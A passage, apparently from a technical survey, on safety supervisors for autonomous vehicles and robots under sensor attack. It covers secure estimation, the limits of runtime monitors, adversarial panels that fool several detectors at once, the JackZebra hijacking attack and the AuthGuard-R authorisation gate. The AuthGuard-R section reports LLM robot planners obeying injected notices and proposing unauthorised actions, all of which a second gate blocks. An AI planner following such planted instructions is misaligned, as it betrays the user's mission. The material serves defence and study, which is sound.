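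Another rule reduced the car's speed whenever detections became unstable. It cut collisions with vanishing vehicles from 27.3% to 9.4% and made journeys 6.8% longer. It could not remove the danger because a controller cannot brake for a vehicle that stays undetected until it is too close.

The exact percentages should be treated with some caution. Ganiuly and colleagues report emergency braking in 6.1% of the runs without errors, but also that the time to collision in those runs never fell below 1.6 seconds. The braking threshold was 1.2 seconds, so it is unclear why the controller braked.

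### Two range readings or three

A supervisor with several sensors may be able to work out which measurement is false. Suppose three sensors measure the distance to the truck, and an attacker can corrupt at most one of them. The readings are 20, 20 and 60 metres. If the true distance were 60 metres, two readings would be false, but the attacker can corrupt only one, so the truck must be 20 metres away.

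If the supervisor has only two sensors and they read 20 and 60 metres, either reading could be false. A faster computer or a better algorithm would not help, because either distance fits everything the supervisor has measured. Averaging the readings would be dangerous, because it gives 40 metres, which is more than the 30 metres at which the supervisor brakes. If the corrupted sensor kept reporting 60 metres, the average would not reach 30 until the car touched the truck.

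The supervisor can instead brake according to the smaller reading. This is safe because one of the two readings is correct, so the truck cannot be closer than the smaller one. But the attacker can then stop the car on an empty road by making one sensor report 20 metres. A third sensor would prevent this. If the readings were 60, 60 and 20, the two matching readings would show that the nearest obstacle is 60 metres away, and the car could continue.

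The same reasoning works for any number of sensors. Suppose there are *N* range sensors and the attacker can corrupt at most *q* of them. If two different distances both fit the readings, at most *q* readings are false under each distance. No reading can match both distances, so every reading is false under at least one of them, and *N* can be at most 2*q*. If *N* is larger than 2*q*, only one distance fits. The supervisor therefore needs three sensors to tolerate one corrupted sensor, and five to tolerate two. *Secure Estimation and Attack Isolation for Connected and Automated Driving* (2021) uses the same count for vehicles that share measurements with each other.

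Real sensors never agree exactly, so *A Secure Sensor Fusion Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2021) examines every group of *N* − *q* sensors and measures how far the readings in each group lie from their average. The supervisor uses the group that agrees best. If three sensors read 20.1, 19.8 and 60 metres, the first two readings lie within 0.15 metres of their average, while the readings in any pair that includes the third lie about 20 metres from theirs, so the supervisor uses the first two.

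An attacker can still make small changes that look like ordinary error. If each uncorrupted reading is within 0.5 metres of the truth, any two distances that fit the readings must both be within 0.5 metres of the same sensor's reading for at least one sensor, so they can differ by at most 1 metre. The supervisor can allow for this by braking 1 metre earlier.

Designers need to calculate an error margin in advance, because a sensor attack can disable a safety filter (a program that corrects unsafe commands) without triggering the system's anomaly detector. *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (2026) describes this risk and gives a method for checking whether the existing margin would be sufficient under such an attack.

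### Sensors that measure different things

Counting sensors is enough when they all measure the same distance, but most machines combine different measurements, such as distance, speed and position, and take them repeatedly as they move. Secure state estimation is the problem of working out the machine's true state when some of these measurements are corrupted. The state is the set of numbers that describes the system at a given moment, such as the distance to the truck and the speed of the car.

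A system is observable if its measurements over time, together with the commands it has received, determine its state. One range sensor makes the car and the truck observable, because two successive distances also give the speed. A speedometer alone is not enough, because the car could be travelling at 15 metres per second at any distance from the truck.

A system is *k*-sparse observable if it stays observable after losing any *k* of its measurement channels, where a channel is one stream of measurements, such as the output of one range sensor. Recovering the state despite *q* corrupted channels requires the system to be 2*q*-sparse observable. For identical range sensors, this means having more than 2*q* of them.

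With mixed sensors, the condition can fail even when there seem to be enough sensors. Suppose the car has two range sensors and a speedometer. Removing both range sensors leaves only the speedometer, which cannot give the distance, so the car cannot tolerate even one corrupted sensor. An attacker could add 40 metres to every reading from one range sensor. Both range sensors would still show the car approaching the truck at 15 metres per second, which would match the speedometer. A cruder attack that doubled every distance would fail, because that sensor would show an approach speed of 30 metres per second, which would not match the other two.

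The condition can also be stricter than safety requires. Suppose the car has three range sensors and one satellite navigation receiver, and the state includes the car's position on the map. An attacker who corrupts the receiver can hide the map position, so the full state is not 2-sparse observable. But avoiding the truck depends only on the distance to it, which the range sensors still determine. This distance is the safety-relevant output, the part of the state on which the safety property depends.

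*Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2024) studies what a controller can do when it cannot recover the system's full state. The attacker knows the whole system and its defence, and can send any values through a fixed number of sensors. The controller considers each group of sensors that could be uncompromised and calculates which states fit that group's measurements. It then looks for a command that is safe for every state found this way. Braking for the nearest possible obstacle is a simple case of this method.

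When sensors disagree, some machines have no command that is sure to be safe. If one sensor on the inverted pendulum from the S3A tests shows the rod leaning left and another shows it leaning right, moving the cart either way could topple the rod. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) finds that a safe command always exists when the system is 2*q*-sparse observable. If the system is only *q*-sparse observable, designers generally cannot check in advance whether a safe command will exist.

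### The theorem on corrupted measurements

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) applied this theory to the Simplex architecture in a mobile phone network. A learned controller balances the load between radio cells, and a supervisor takes over before any cell becomes overloaded. Some of the load measurements come from phones, which an attacker can own.

Al-Eryani's main result is about a supervisor that intervenes only when the system has actually left a region in which the learned controller may operate freely. With no measurement noise or reaction delay, such a supervisor keeps the system safe against any attack on *q* channels if and only if the safety-relevant output is 2*q*-sparse observable, meaning that the remaining measurements still determine that output after any 2*q* channels are removed.

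The model is linear. The state *x* changes from one step to the next according to a matrix *A*, the measurements are *Cx*, and the safety-relevant output is *Hx*. Let *C*ᵣ be the part of *C* that remains after the removal of 2*q* channels. The condition is that, for every choice of those channels and every difference *z* between two states,

if *C*ᵣ*A*ᵏ*z* = 0 for all *k* ≥ 0, then *Hz* = 0.

If two states produce the same remaining measurements at every step, they must therefore have the same safety-relevant output.

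The condition is enough for the supervisor to determine the true safety-relevant output, even if it does not know the full state. Suppose two states both fit the supervisor's measurements, each with at most *q* corrupted channels. Their predicted measurements agree at every step on all but at most 2*q* channels, so by the condition they have the same safety-relevant output. The true state is one of the states that fit, so this shared output is the true one, and the ordinary Simplex argument applies.

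The supervisor needs this condition. If it fails, some difference *z* matters for safety but affects at most 2*q* channels. The learned controller, which the attacker may also influence, moves the system from a safe state *x* to an unsafe state *x* + *z*. The attacker corrupts half of the affected channels by subtracting the effect of *z*, so they show *x*. The other half show *x* + *z*, and the remaining channels look the same in either state.

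Two explanations now fit the supervisor's measurements. Either the system is unsafe and the attacker controls the first half, or it is safe and the attacker controls the second half. Each requires at most *q* corrupted channels. The supervisor must leave the learned controller in charge when the system is safe. Because the measurements are identical in the unsafe case, it leaves the controller in charge there too.

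The two range sensors are the smallest example. The truck is 20 metres away, and the attacker makes one sensor report 60. The supervisor would receive the same readings if the truck were 60 metres away and the other sensor were false, so if it must not brake in that case, it cannot brake in this one. The threshold is 2*q* rather than *q* because the attacker needs to falsify only half of the measurements to prevent the supervisor from telling which half is false.

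The argument assumes that the learned controller can bring the system into the hidden unsafe state. In some of Al-Eryani's simulated networks, the controller could influence too few cells to do this. A car's planner can do it just by continuing to drive towards the truck.

#### Staying safe by stopping more often

The second half of the theorem does not apply to a supervisor that intervenes whenever any plausible state is unsafe. Al-Eryani simulated several supervisors under one attack, measuring load on a scale where a cell becomes overloaded at 1.

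| How the supervisor handles conflicting explanations | Highest load | Takes over at |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts one explanation, which the attacker can influence | 52.9 | Never |
| Fits a single estimate to all the measurements | 0.77 | Step 14 |
| Takes over as soon as the explanations disagree | 0.23 | Step 5 |
| Takes over when the worst explanation nears the limit | 0.58 | Step 13 |

The single estimate survived this attack, but using it is rather like averaging 20 and 60 metres, which would let the car hit the truck. Intervening only when the worst explanation approaches the limit is more dependable. This kept the network safe and left the learned controller in charge for longer than intervening at every disagreement, but it failed when it used an estimate that was several steps old.

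The attacker can still trigger this supervisor's fallback just by making a dangerous state plausible, so the method turns a possible safety failure into a loss of availability. The fallback must also work without knowing which explanation is correct. Braking for a stationary truck meets this requirement, but balancing a pendulum does not.

Measurement noise widens the range of plausible states. Al-Eryani shows that their safety-relevant outputs can differ by at most

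2*v*/*γ*,

where *v* limits the noise and *γ* measures how strongly the remaining channels respond to a change in the safety-relevant output. For one reading from each of three range sensors, *γ* is 1. With errors of up to 0.5 metres, the formula gives the same 1 metre as before. If *γ* is very small, the plausible range becomes so wide that the fallback has to run almost all the time.

### Channels beyond the attacker's reach

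The theorem allows for an attacker who might control any *q* channels, but designers may know that some channels are harder to reach. In the mobile network, an attacker with a few phones can influence the measurements from phones but cannot forge a counter inside the base station.

Al-Eryani compared the two assumptions on a ring of six cells with six phone-based channels and a varying number of trusted counters. The table gives the largest number of corrupted channels the supervisor could tolerate.

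| Trusted counters | If the attacker could control any channel | If the attacker could control only phone channels |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |

With two trusted counters, the supervisor still needed some of the phone measurements to determine the state of the network, and it could tolerate corruption in only two of the six phone channels. Three counters were enough to determine the state on their own, so the supervisor could ignore the phones and tolerate corruption in all six channels. A fourth counter gave no further protection against this attacker.

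Suppose a car's four range sensors report 20, 60, 60 and 60 metres. A majority vote gives 60. If the designer has good evidence that the attacker can reach only the last three sensors, the supervisor can use the first one and brake, however many of the other readings are false.

The evidence that the attacker cannot reach that one sensor is therefore critical. If the attacker can reach it, the supervisor will follow a false reading and ignore three correct ones, whereas majority voting would have tolerated the attack.

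The position of trusted sensors matters too. In one of Al-Eryani's comparisons, the supervisor can tolerate two corrupted channels if its two counters are neighbours, but only one if they are on opposite sides of the ring. The effect depends on the layout of the network, so designers have to calculate it for each system instead of simply spreading the sensors out.

### From a mobile network to a car

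The central argument applies to cars as well as radio cells, because no supervisor can respond correctly to both a safe and an unsafe situation if they produce the same measurements. The figures of two and six apply only to the small network they describe.

The linear model also describes LiDAR scans poorly, because one obstacle can block the view of another. It assumes that the attacker controls the same channels throughout, but Al-Eryani notes that an attacker who switches between channels can defeat systems that would survive a fixed attack. On the road, an attacker could target one sensor when the car is far away and another when it is near.

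Applying the theorem to perception also requires care in deciding what counts as a channel. A single roadside laser can affect all 32 beams of a LiDAR, so the beams do not provide 32 independent measurements of the truck. Adding a second LiDAR may not help much. Sato and colleagues see no great technical difficulty in attacking several at once. They also point out that LiDARs can interfere with each other, so probably only one covers each part of the scene.

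Different types of sensor are harder to deceive together, but the number of useful channels can change during a journey. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (Aaryan and Zhou, 2026) describes this problem for thermal cameras, which some vehicles use at night. When ordinary cameras are unreliable in the dark, a fusion system may rely on the thermal camera alone, so one false heat pattern can determine the result. A car with three useful measurements by day may have only two at night, when corrupting one is enough to create the dilemma of 20 and 60 metres.

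#### One LiDAR for both the network and the supervisor

In the example, the attacker has to deceive the camera and the LiDAR separately. But if the learned layer and the supervisor share a LiDAR, one attack on it can remove the truck from both obstacle lists, so the supervisor detects no difference between them.

Whether this causes a collision depends on how the learned layer combines its sensors. *SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, finds that LiDAR removal leads to a crash only if the attack continues almost without interruption and the LiDAR outweighs the other sensors in the fusion. If the camera has enough influence, the truck may stay on the learned layer's list and the planner can still brake, so the attacker would need the panel as well.

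## What happens when the supervisor uses outputs of the untrusted network

A supervisor with its own sensors can still come to depend on the learned layer if it uses that layer's results. Designers have a good reason to use them. The LiDAR detector in Perception Simplex finds obstacles but not lanes, so the supervisor may brake for a car parked harmlessly beside the road. The learned layer's lane detection could show that the car is not in the way.

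The problem appeared in the original tests, when Bansal and colleagues put an obstacle in the next lane. The supervisor sometimes braked when Apollo alone did not, partly because of brief false detections. The effect on speed was small, but the car had started at only 1 metre per second.

If the supervisor relies on lane boundaries from the untrusted network and they are wrong, it can fail even though its code, its LiDAR and the brakes all work. The lane detector may then belong to the trusted computing base. According to Bansal and colleagues, the safety standards for road vehicles and aircraft software prohibit a safety layer from using unverifiable outputs of this kind. Their *Synergistic Simplex* sets out conditions under which they consider it acceptable. In its design, the supervisor also sends information to the learned layer.

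### Sending constraints to the planner

Perception Simplex brakes as soon as it finds a dangerous fault. Synergistic Simplex gives the planner a chance to correct its plan:

1. The planner proposes an action, and the supervisor checks it.
2. If the action is unsafe, the supervisor tells the planner which constraint it violates, for example by sending the position of the truck.
3. The planner proposes a new action, and the supervisor checks that too.
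4. If the new action is also unsafe, the supervisor brakes.

Bansal and colleagues prove that the resulting action is always safe. It is either one the supervisor has approved or the fallback action. The proof assumes that the check never approves an unsafe action, that the car starts in a state where the fallback works, and that the fallback keeps it in such states.

This direction adds little risk from an attacker, because the supervisor checks the planner's answer instead of trusting it. Sha's unverified sorting program was safe to use for the same reason. But Sha's program had a time limit, and the published algorithm for Synergistic Simplex has none. An attack that slows the learned layer, like the one on Pix2Seq, could keep the supervisor waiting until it is too late to brake. The supervisor therefore needs a deadline that leaves enough time to brake.

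TransFuser++ cannot accept outside constraints, so Bansal and colleagues tested this link separately in the nuPlan simulator. The learned layer missed an obstacle in the car's lane, but the car still completed its route in 29 of 39 runs (74%). In those runs, the planner changed lanes before the car reached the zone where the supervisor brakes. They compared this with tests in the CARLA simulator, where no car finished the route, but those tests used a different learned layer, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the link and how much from the planner.

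### Borrowing the lane boundaries

The supervisor uses the network's lane boundaries to decide how strongly to react to an obstacle. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, only releases the throttle for one in a neighbouring lane, and ignores anything farther away.

Bansal and colleagues tested this in CARLA, again with replayed driving commands and a stationary obstacle, in clear weather with no other traffic. The obstacle stood in the car's lane in one experiment and in the next lane, close to the car's lane, in the other. They ran each design ten times in each experiment.

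| Design | Collisions, obstacle in lane | Routes completed, obstacle in lane | Collisions, obstacle near lane | Routes completed, obstacle near lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

With the near-lane obstacle, using the network's outputs raised the completion rate from 0.1 to 0.7. The supervisor still stopped the car in three runs because, according to the lane boundaries, the obstacle reached slightly into the car's lane. Each run ended when the car came to a full stop, so a false alarm that stopped the car counted as a failure even if the car might have continued afterward.

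A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but ten runs are too few to estimate the size of the benefit precisely. If the runs are independent, seven completions in ten runs are compatible with a true completion rate from about 35% to 93%.

The collision figures provide less evidence about borrowing than they seem to. An unsupervised car also passed the near-lane obstacle safely, so that experiment could not reveal a dangerous failure to brake. Bansal and colleagues also assumed correct lane boundaries throughout and did not test what the supervisor does when they are false, so the safety argument rests on their theorems.

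### Independent, upstream and downstream functions

The theorems use a fault graph, a diagram in which each point is a function such as lane detection or planning. An arrow runs from one function to another if the second depends on the first, and each arrow is labeled with the probability that a fault will pass along it. The graph contains no loops, and every path ends at the same function, such as the planner.

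Bansal and colleagues classify each function by its relation to the learned obstacle detector, which is the part that the supervisor checks.

| Class | Relation to the obstacle detector | Example | May the supervisor use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | No path of arrows connects them | Lane detector | Yes |
| Upstream | The obstacle detector depends on it | Preprocessing of sensor data | No |
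| Downstream | It depends on the obstacle detector | Planner | No, because it would create a loop |

Suppose the obstacle detector misses the truck but the lane detector works. The supervisor gets the truck's position from its own LiDAR and correct lane boundaries from the network, so it brakes. A fault in the obstacle detector cannot spread to the lane detector, because no arrows lead from one to the other. Using the output of an independent function therefore preserves the guarantee that a fault in the obstacle detector alone will not cause a crash.

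A supervisor that uses the output of an upstream function loses its safety guarantee. Suppose a preprocessing fault deletes a truck from the obstacle detector's input. In Perception Simplex, the supervisor does not use that input, so it still brakes. If it did, the same fault could disable both the detector and the supervisor. If a missed obstacle causes a failure with probability 0.9 and the preprocessing fault disables the supervisor with probability 0.5, using that input raises the probability of failure from zero to 0.45.

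Bansal and colleagues leave downstream functions to future work because their model cannot represent a loop. But the collision check in Perception Simplex already uses the planned path to predict where the car will be, which is reasonable if the car follows that path. An attacker who controlled the planner's software could report a path around the truck while commanding the car to drive straight ahead, and the check would find no danger. A supervisor that predicted the car's path from its own measurements of speed and steering would not depend on the planned path.

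### When lane and obstacle detection both fail

The guarantee for independent functions does not cover simultaneous faults in lane and obstacle detection. Bansal and colleagues calculate the risk in that case from three probabilities:

- *f*₁ is the probability that wrong lanes cause a failure through the planner, for example by making the car drift out of its lane.
- *f*₂ is the probability that a missed obstacle causes a failure if the supervisor does not intervene.
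- *f*₃ is the probability that wrong lanes make the supervisor fail.

Take *f*₁ = 0.1, *f*₂ = 0.9 and *f*₃ = 0.5 as an illustration. Without a supervisor, the car avoids failure only if neither fault causes one, so the failure probability is

1 − (1 − 0.1)(1 − 0.9) = 0.91.

Perception Simplex removes the danger from the missed obstacle and leaves only the 0.1 from the wrong lanes. In Synergistic Simplex, the missed obstacle causes a failure only if the wrong lanes also disable the supervisor, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The total is

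*f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃ − *f*₁*f*₂*f*₃ = 0.1 + 0.45 − 0.045 = 0.505.

| What has failed | No supervisor | Perception Simplex | Synergistic Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane detection only | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Obstacle detection only | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.505 |

Bansal and colleagues describe the added risk as marginal, but its size depends on *f*₃. The failure probability is about 0.108 if *f*₃ is 0.01, hardly more than with Perception Simplex, but rises to 0.91 if *f*₃ is 1, in which case the supervisor gives no protection.

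For accidental faults, *f*₃ may well be small, because most lane errors do not place the truck in another lane. But an attacker would look for an error that does.

### One adversarial input, two false outputs

Bansal and colleagues did not apply this model to an attacker. The main question is how often lane and obstacle detection fail together.

In the fault graph, "independent" means only that neither detector uses the other's output. Both can process the same camera image, and Bansal and colleagues explicitly allow this. But a shared input is enough to make two systems' failures positively correlated, as Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, explain. For two systems A and B, they give the formula

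*P*(both fail) = *Q*ₐ*Q*ᵦ + cov(*θ*ₐ, *θ*ᵦ).

Here *Q*ₐ and *Q*ᵦ are the average failure probabilities, and *θ*ₐ and *θ*ᵦ are the failure probabilities for each input. The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one system tend to be hard for the other.

Suppose an attacker prepares one approach in a thousand so that the lane detector and the obstacle detector each have an 80% chance of failing. On the rest, each fails once in a thousand. Each detector's overall failure rate is then about 1.8 in a thousand. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimate of about 3 joint failures per million approaches, but the actual number is about 640, and nearly all of them happen on the prepared approaches.

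Obelheiro, Bessani and colleagues (2006) draw the same distinction for computer networks in *How Practical are Intrusion-Tolerant Distributed Systems?* They consider it reasonable to assume that components fail independently when failures are accidental, but not when someone may launch a coordinated attack on several of them.

#### A shared encoder

The detectors may also share most of their network. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) trained TransFuser++ to produce several outputs from one encoder, including vehicle boxes and an overhead map of the road that shows lane markings.

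Such sharing is common because it saves computing time. *YOLOP* (Wu, Liao and colleagues, 2021) uses one encoder for traffic objects, drivable road and lanes, and its network processed 23 frames a second on a small onboard computer. *A Survey on Deep Multi-Task Learning in Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) links the popularity of lightweight multi-output networks to the tight deadlines and limited computing power in vehicles.

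A shared encoder creates much the same danger as using the output of an upstream function. A fault in the encoder can reach the obstacle detector directly and the supervisor through the lane detector. The supervisor is not allowed to use the encoder's output, because the encoder is upstream of the obstacle detector. But it is allowed to use the lane boundaries calculated from that output, because the lane detector and the obstacle detector do not depend on each other.

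Experiments support the concern. *Adversarial Attacks on Multi-task Visual Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2021) found that attacking one task in a network with a shared encoder also affected the others. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), Chen, Monteuuis and Petit found that errors can spread even between separate networks. They ran white-box attacks on object detectors and on segmentation networks, which outline each object, and measured accuracy with a standard score out of 100.

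When a detector and a segmentation network had the same type of encoder, an attack on the detector cut the segmentation network's score from 19.8 to 1.5, and an attack on the segmentation network cut the detector's score from 30.2 to 8.8. The effect was usually weaker when the encoders were of different types. For example, the attack on the detector cut the score of a segmentation network with a different encoder from 21.0 to 9.4. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest that giving each task a different encoder may be more secure.

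Both of their tasks look for the same objects. Obstacle and lane detection look for different things, so attacks might spread less easily between them. A low score also does not mean that the attacker gets the errors they want. To defeat Synergistic Simplex, the truck has to disappear from the obstacle list while the lane boundaries place it outside the car's lane.

#### Optimising for both errors

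An attacker with white-box access does not have to hope that an attack on one task will spread to the other. They can optimise a panel *p* for both errors at once:

maximise E[*L*_obstacle(*p*) + *λL*_lane(*p*)] over *p*.

The first term rewards hiding the truck, the second rewards moving the lane boundaries, and *λ* sets their relative importance. As before, E is the average over many images and viewing conditions.

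Researchers have already built attacks with combined objectives. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, summed the losses for tracking, mapping, prediction and planning to train more robust models. They also injected noise inside the network, which a printed panel cannot do. *UniAda* (2026) describes a single image perturbation that causes errors in both speed and steering across a driving sequence.

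A panel gives the attacker less freedom than a perturbation of the whole image. In *Model-Agnostic Defense for Lane Detection against Adversarial Attack* (2021), changes across the whole image could produce almost exactly the false lane the attacker wanted, whereas a patch affected the lanes only in a small area around it. But a panel on the back of the truck is close to the lane boundaries that the supervisor needs to locate, which are those beside the truck.

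Suppose the truck is 2.5 metres wide and stands in the middle of a lane 3.5 metres wide. An attack has to shift the lane boundaries beside it by 3 metres to put the whole truck in the neighbouring lane. If the attack succeeds, the supervisor detects the truck 30 metres away but only releases the throttle. If the car then slows at 0.5 metres per second squared, it hits the truck at about 14 metres per second, or 50 kilometres an hour, whereas with Perception Simplex it would have stopped.

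None of these studies tested such a panel, and it may be hard to make one that works throughout the approach. The panel would have to cause two errors instead of one, but it would not have to affect the LiDAR.

### Do the lanes have to be right anyway?

Bansal and colleagues argue that assuming the detected lanes are correct does not weaken their guarantee, because a car with faulty lane detection might drift into oncoming traffic whether or not its supervisor uses the lanes. They compare the assumption to the usual one that the brakes work, and describe lane detection as a comparatively mature technology.

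This argument is reasonable for accidental faults that persist and affect the car's steering, but weaker for a false lane boundary that appears only beside the truck. On a straight road, the car might stay in its lane, and Perception Simplex would still stop the car. The original theorem for Perception Simplex does not require correct lane detection. Synergistic Simplex preserves the guarantee only if the guarantee is narrowed to cases where only obstacle detection is faulty.

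In TransFuser++, false lane boundaries need not affect the steering, because a separate part of the network produces the path that the car follows. The lane map is an auxiliary output that helps train the encoder. With the earlier TransFuser model, Jaeger and colleagues observed cases where the road map was accurate but the planned path was wrong. An attacker would instead want the map to be false while the path continues straight towards the truck.

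The comparison with brakes also overlooks that an attacker can deceive a neural network with a printed panel but can't disable a car's brakes with one. The test for what belongs in the trusted computing base allows the learned layer to produce the worst possible outputs, and with those outputs Synergistic Simplex could let the car hit the truck. The lane detector, its encoder and the camera therefore all become part of the trusted computing base. An attacker who connected a laptop in place of the camera could previously hide the truck only from the learned layer, but could now also keep the supervisor from braking.

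## Attacks that leave the safety property intact: diversion and forced stops

A car that drives to the wrong address without hitting anything satisfies the property "no collision with a stationary obstacle", and so does a car that stands still all day. A supervisor that enforces only this property will not prevent the diversion and may cause the stop. An attacker can bring about either outcome without corrupting the supervisor's sensors, its code or the brakes.

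Physical safety therefore has to be kept apart from availability and from task integrity, which means that the machine carries out the task its user gave it, such as taking this passenger to this address. (The integrity violations in the NIST taxonomy concern a model's outputs, whereas task integrity concerns the whole machine.)

### What a monitor can enforce

Rushby argued informally that a kernel can forbid wrong actions but cannot guarantee arrival. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) proved a more general result about any monitor that watches a program step by step and halts it before it breaks a rule. Such a monitor has information only about the steps so far, so it can enforce a rule only if every violation occurs within a finite number of steps and nothing the program does later can undo it. Computer scientists call such rules safety properties, even if they have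 nothing to do with physical danger.

"No collision" is a safety property in this sense, but "the passenger eventually arrives" is not, because a car that has been stuck for hours might still get there. Adding a deadline makes arrival a safety property, since a car that must arrive within 40 minutes is definitely late after 41. But stopping the car cannot prevent it from being late. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, separates the actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, and the passing of time clearly belongs to the second group.

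A monitor never violates a safety property by forbidding too much. For example, a supervisor that never lets the car move satisfies "no collision". A proof of that property therefore does not limit how often the supervisor stops the car or who can trigger those stops.

Diversion is easier to prevent in principle. "Stay on the authorised route" is a safety property, because the car has definitely violated it as soon as it makes a wrong turn. A supervisor could enforce this rule, but the Simplex designs for perception do not include it.

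### JackZebra: diverting a car that drives normally

In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) built an attack of this kind, called JackZebra. The attacker drives in front of the victim in a vehicle with a screen on its back. Images on the screen influence the victim's steering, and the attacker's system changes them based on how the victim responds. The victim's software keeps trying to return to its planned route.

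In the main experiments, the attacker knows the weights of the victim's driving model, or of a similar model, but has no access to the victim's live outputs or planned route. Sun and colleagues call this a grey-box attack, although the attacker has white-box access to the network. They also tried images made for one version of a model on two other versions. On the four routes they tested, the victim followed the attacker's route for at least 79% of its length.

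In their main test, Sun and colleagues attacked two driving models, SimLingo and TCP, in the CARLA simulator. They used 39 false routes, each with one to three intersections where the attacker's route differed from the victim's. A hijack succeeded if the victim came within about six metres of the attacker's destination before time ran out. Each model was hijacked on 34 of the 39 routes. Across both models, the attack succeeded in 25 of 26 runs with one intersection and 20 of 26 with three. Most failures came from simulator crashes, narrow roads, or traffic and red lights that obstructed the attacker, so they are weak evidence that the models could resist the attack.

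The hijacked cars drove much like cars that took the same routes on purpose, but they braked hard less than half as often. They ran no red lights. At two of five stop signs, the hijacked car stopped behind the attacker's vehicle but did not stop again at the line. A supervisor that enforced stop signs would have caught these two violations, which human drivers also often commit, but it would not have detected that the car was going to the wrong place.

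Sun and colleagues describe no independent supervisor on the victim. Its sensors were a forward camera, a satellite navigation receiver, inertial sensors and a speedometer. They tested only one defence, a filter that smooths suspicious parts of each image. With the filter, hijacks succeeded on 9 of 14 routes instead of 13, but in four of the five failed hijacks the victim still covered 98% to 99% of the attacker's route.

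Perception Simplex would probably not have helped either, because JackZebra hides no obstacles and keeps the victim on open road. A rule about following distance might hinder the attack by accident. The attacker's vehicle stayed about 12 metres ahead, and a supervisor that required a 1.8-second gap would let the victim follow that closely only below 6.7 metres per second. The attacker might get around this with a larger screen.

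The physical evidence is much more limited. Sun and colleagues tested a small model car indoors that was meant to drive straight ahead, and used a phone to display the attack images. In one room, the car's steering averaged 20.5 degrees left with one image and 13.1 degrees right with another, compared with 1.4 degrees right with no image. This shows that the images can steer a real camera-guided car, but the car had no route to leave and the test included no intersections.

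### AuthGuard-R: a second gate for the task

Robots that get their plans from a language model can also be diverted, sometimes by just a printed notice. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a hospital robot that has to take a package of medicine to Nurse Station 101. On the way, its camera captures a notice saying that Station 101 is closed and all deliveries should go to Station 103. The language model changes the plan, and the robot drives safely to the wrong station.

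Chepuri and Srivastava call this safety-compliant mission hijacking and define it with three yes-or-no values. Let *X* be 1 if the robot can carry out the plan, *S* be 1 if the safety check accepts every action in it, and *A* be 1 if the user's mission authorises every action. The plan is a successful hijack when

*X* · *S* · (1 − *A*) = 1.

The robot must be able to carry out the plan, the plan must pass the safety check, and at least one action must be unauthorised.

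AuthGuard-R adds a second gate that checks authorisation, and the robot acts only if both gates accept the action. Before the robot starts, an operator confirms a structured version of the mission and signs it digitally. The second gate checks each proposed action against the signed mission, comparing the robot's identity, the type of action, the object, the locations, numerical limits such as speed, the expiry time and any extra approvals. It also records which channel each value came from. The planner may use text from the camera, such as a notice that a station is closed, but only a newly signed mission can change the destination.

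The attacker in this threat model controls the planner completely and may know all the rules of both gates. As with Perception Simplex, the proof therefore does not depend on how the planner behaves. It does depend on a trusted computing base that Chepuri and Srivastava list explicitly:

- the program that turns the user's request into a structured mission
- the encoder that puts this mission into a standard form for signing
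- the signing keys
- the authorisation gate and the safety gate
- the register of active and completed missions
- the clock
- the software that estimates the robot's state, including its location
- the emergency controller

They also rely on a correct translation of the planner's output into standard actions.

A first test used eleven unauthorised actions that were physically safe. The safety gate alone accepted all eleven, as intended. With the second gate added, the system rejected all eleven and accepted seven legitimate actions.

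They then tested whether real planners would propose such actions after reading or hearing an injected instruction. The planners were Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, and Qwen2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba. In half of the trials the instructions came from fixed templates, and in the other half a second copy of the model rewrote them after each attempt.

| Planner | Injected instructions | Trials with an unauthorised action | Rejected by the second gate |
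|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Fixed | 11 of 60 | 11 of 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Adaptive | 12 of 60 | 12 of 12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Fixed | 50 of 60 | 50 of 50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Adaptive | 36 of 60 | 36 of 36 |

The gate rejected all 109 unauthorised actions, although one planner proposed almost four times as many as the other. This is good evidence that a fixed check can compensate for a planner that is easy to mislead. The evidence is weaker for robots, because the experiments used symbolic actions without a simulator or a physical machine. Seven legitimate actions are also too few to show that the gate rarely blocks them. Even with no rejections among the seven, the true rejection rate could be as high as about one in three.

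In an early run, the signed mission itself was wrong. The user meant the robot to return to base only if its battery was low, but the mission left out this condition, so the gate let the robot return without checking for a low battery. After Chepuri and Srivastava added the condition, the gate rejected the same action.

The gate can check that the planned action is to pick up package 17, but another component has to identify that package. If that component is the robot's camera network, an attacker with white-box access to the network might use an adversarial sticker to make the robot take the wrong package with a fully authorised action. Such a sticker would be less likely to work on a simple barcode reader, though an attacker could still swap the barcodes. Location raises the same problem, because the gate will accept a delivery in Room 103 if the robot's software wrongly places the robot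 in Room 101.

### Using the fallback to stop the machine

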